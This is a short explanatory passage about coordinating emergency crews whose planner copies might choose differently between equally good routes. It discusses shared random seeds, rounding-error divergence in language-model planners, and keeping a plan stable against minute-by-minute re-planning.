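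Variety does the most harm when teams have to anticipate one another. Suppose the radio fails, and crews B and C each ask their own copy of the planner where to go. If each copy chooses between the two 18-minute plans with equal odds, half the time they will choose different plans, and both crews will go to the same incident and leave the other incident without help. Each plan is valid by itself, so a checker on either crew's computer would accept it.

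The crews can avoid this without giving up chance. If they agree on a random number before losing contact, and a fixed program uses it to choose between the two plans, they will always choose the same one. Each caller still has a 50% chance of the extra minute. With language-model planners, a shared random seed might not be enough, because rounding errors could still make two copies of the model write different plans.

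The same problem can occur with a single planner that updates its plan every minute. If it sends crew B to incident 2, then to incident 3, then back again, the crew may spend most of its time turning round. The office can prevent this by keeping the current plan unless the new one saves more than a set amount of time. Fixing a seed would not be enough, because the crews' positions and the request change between updates.
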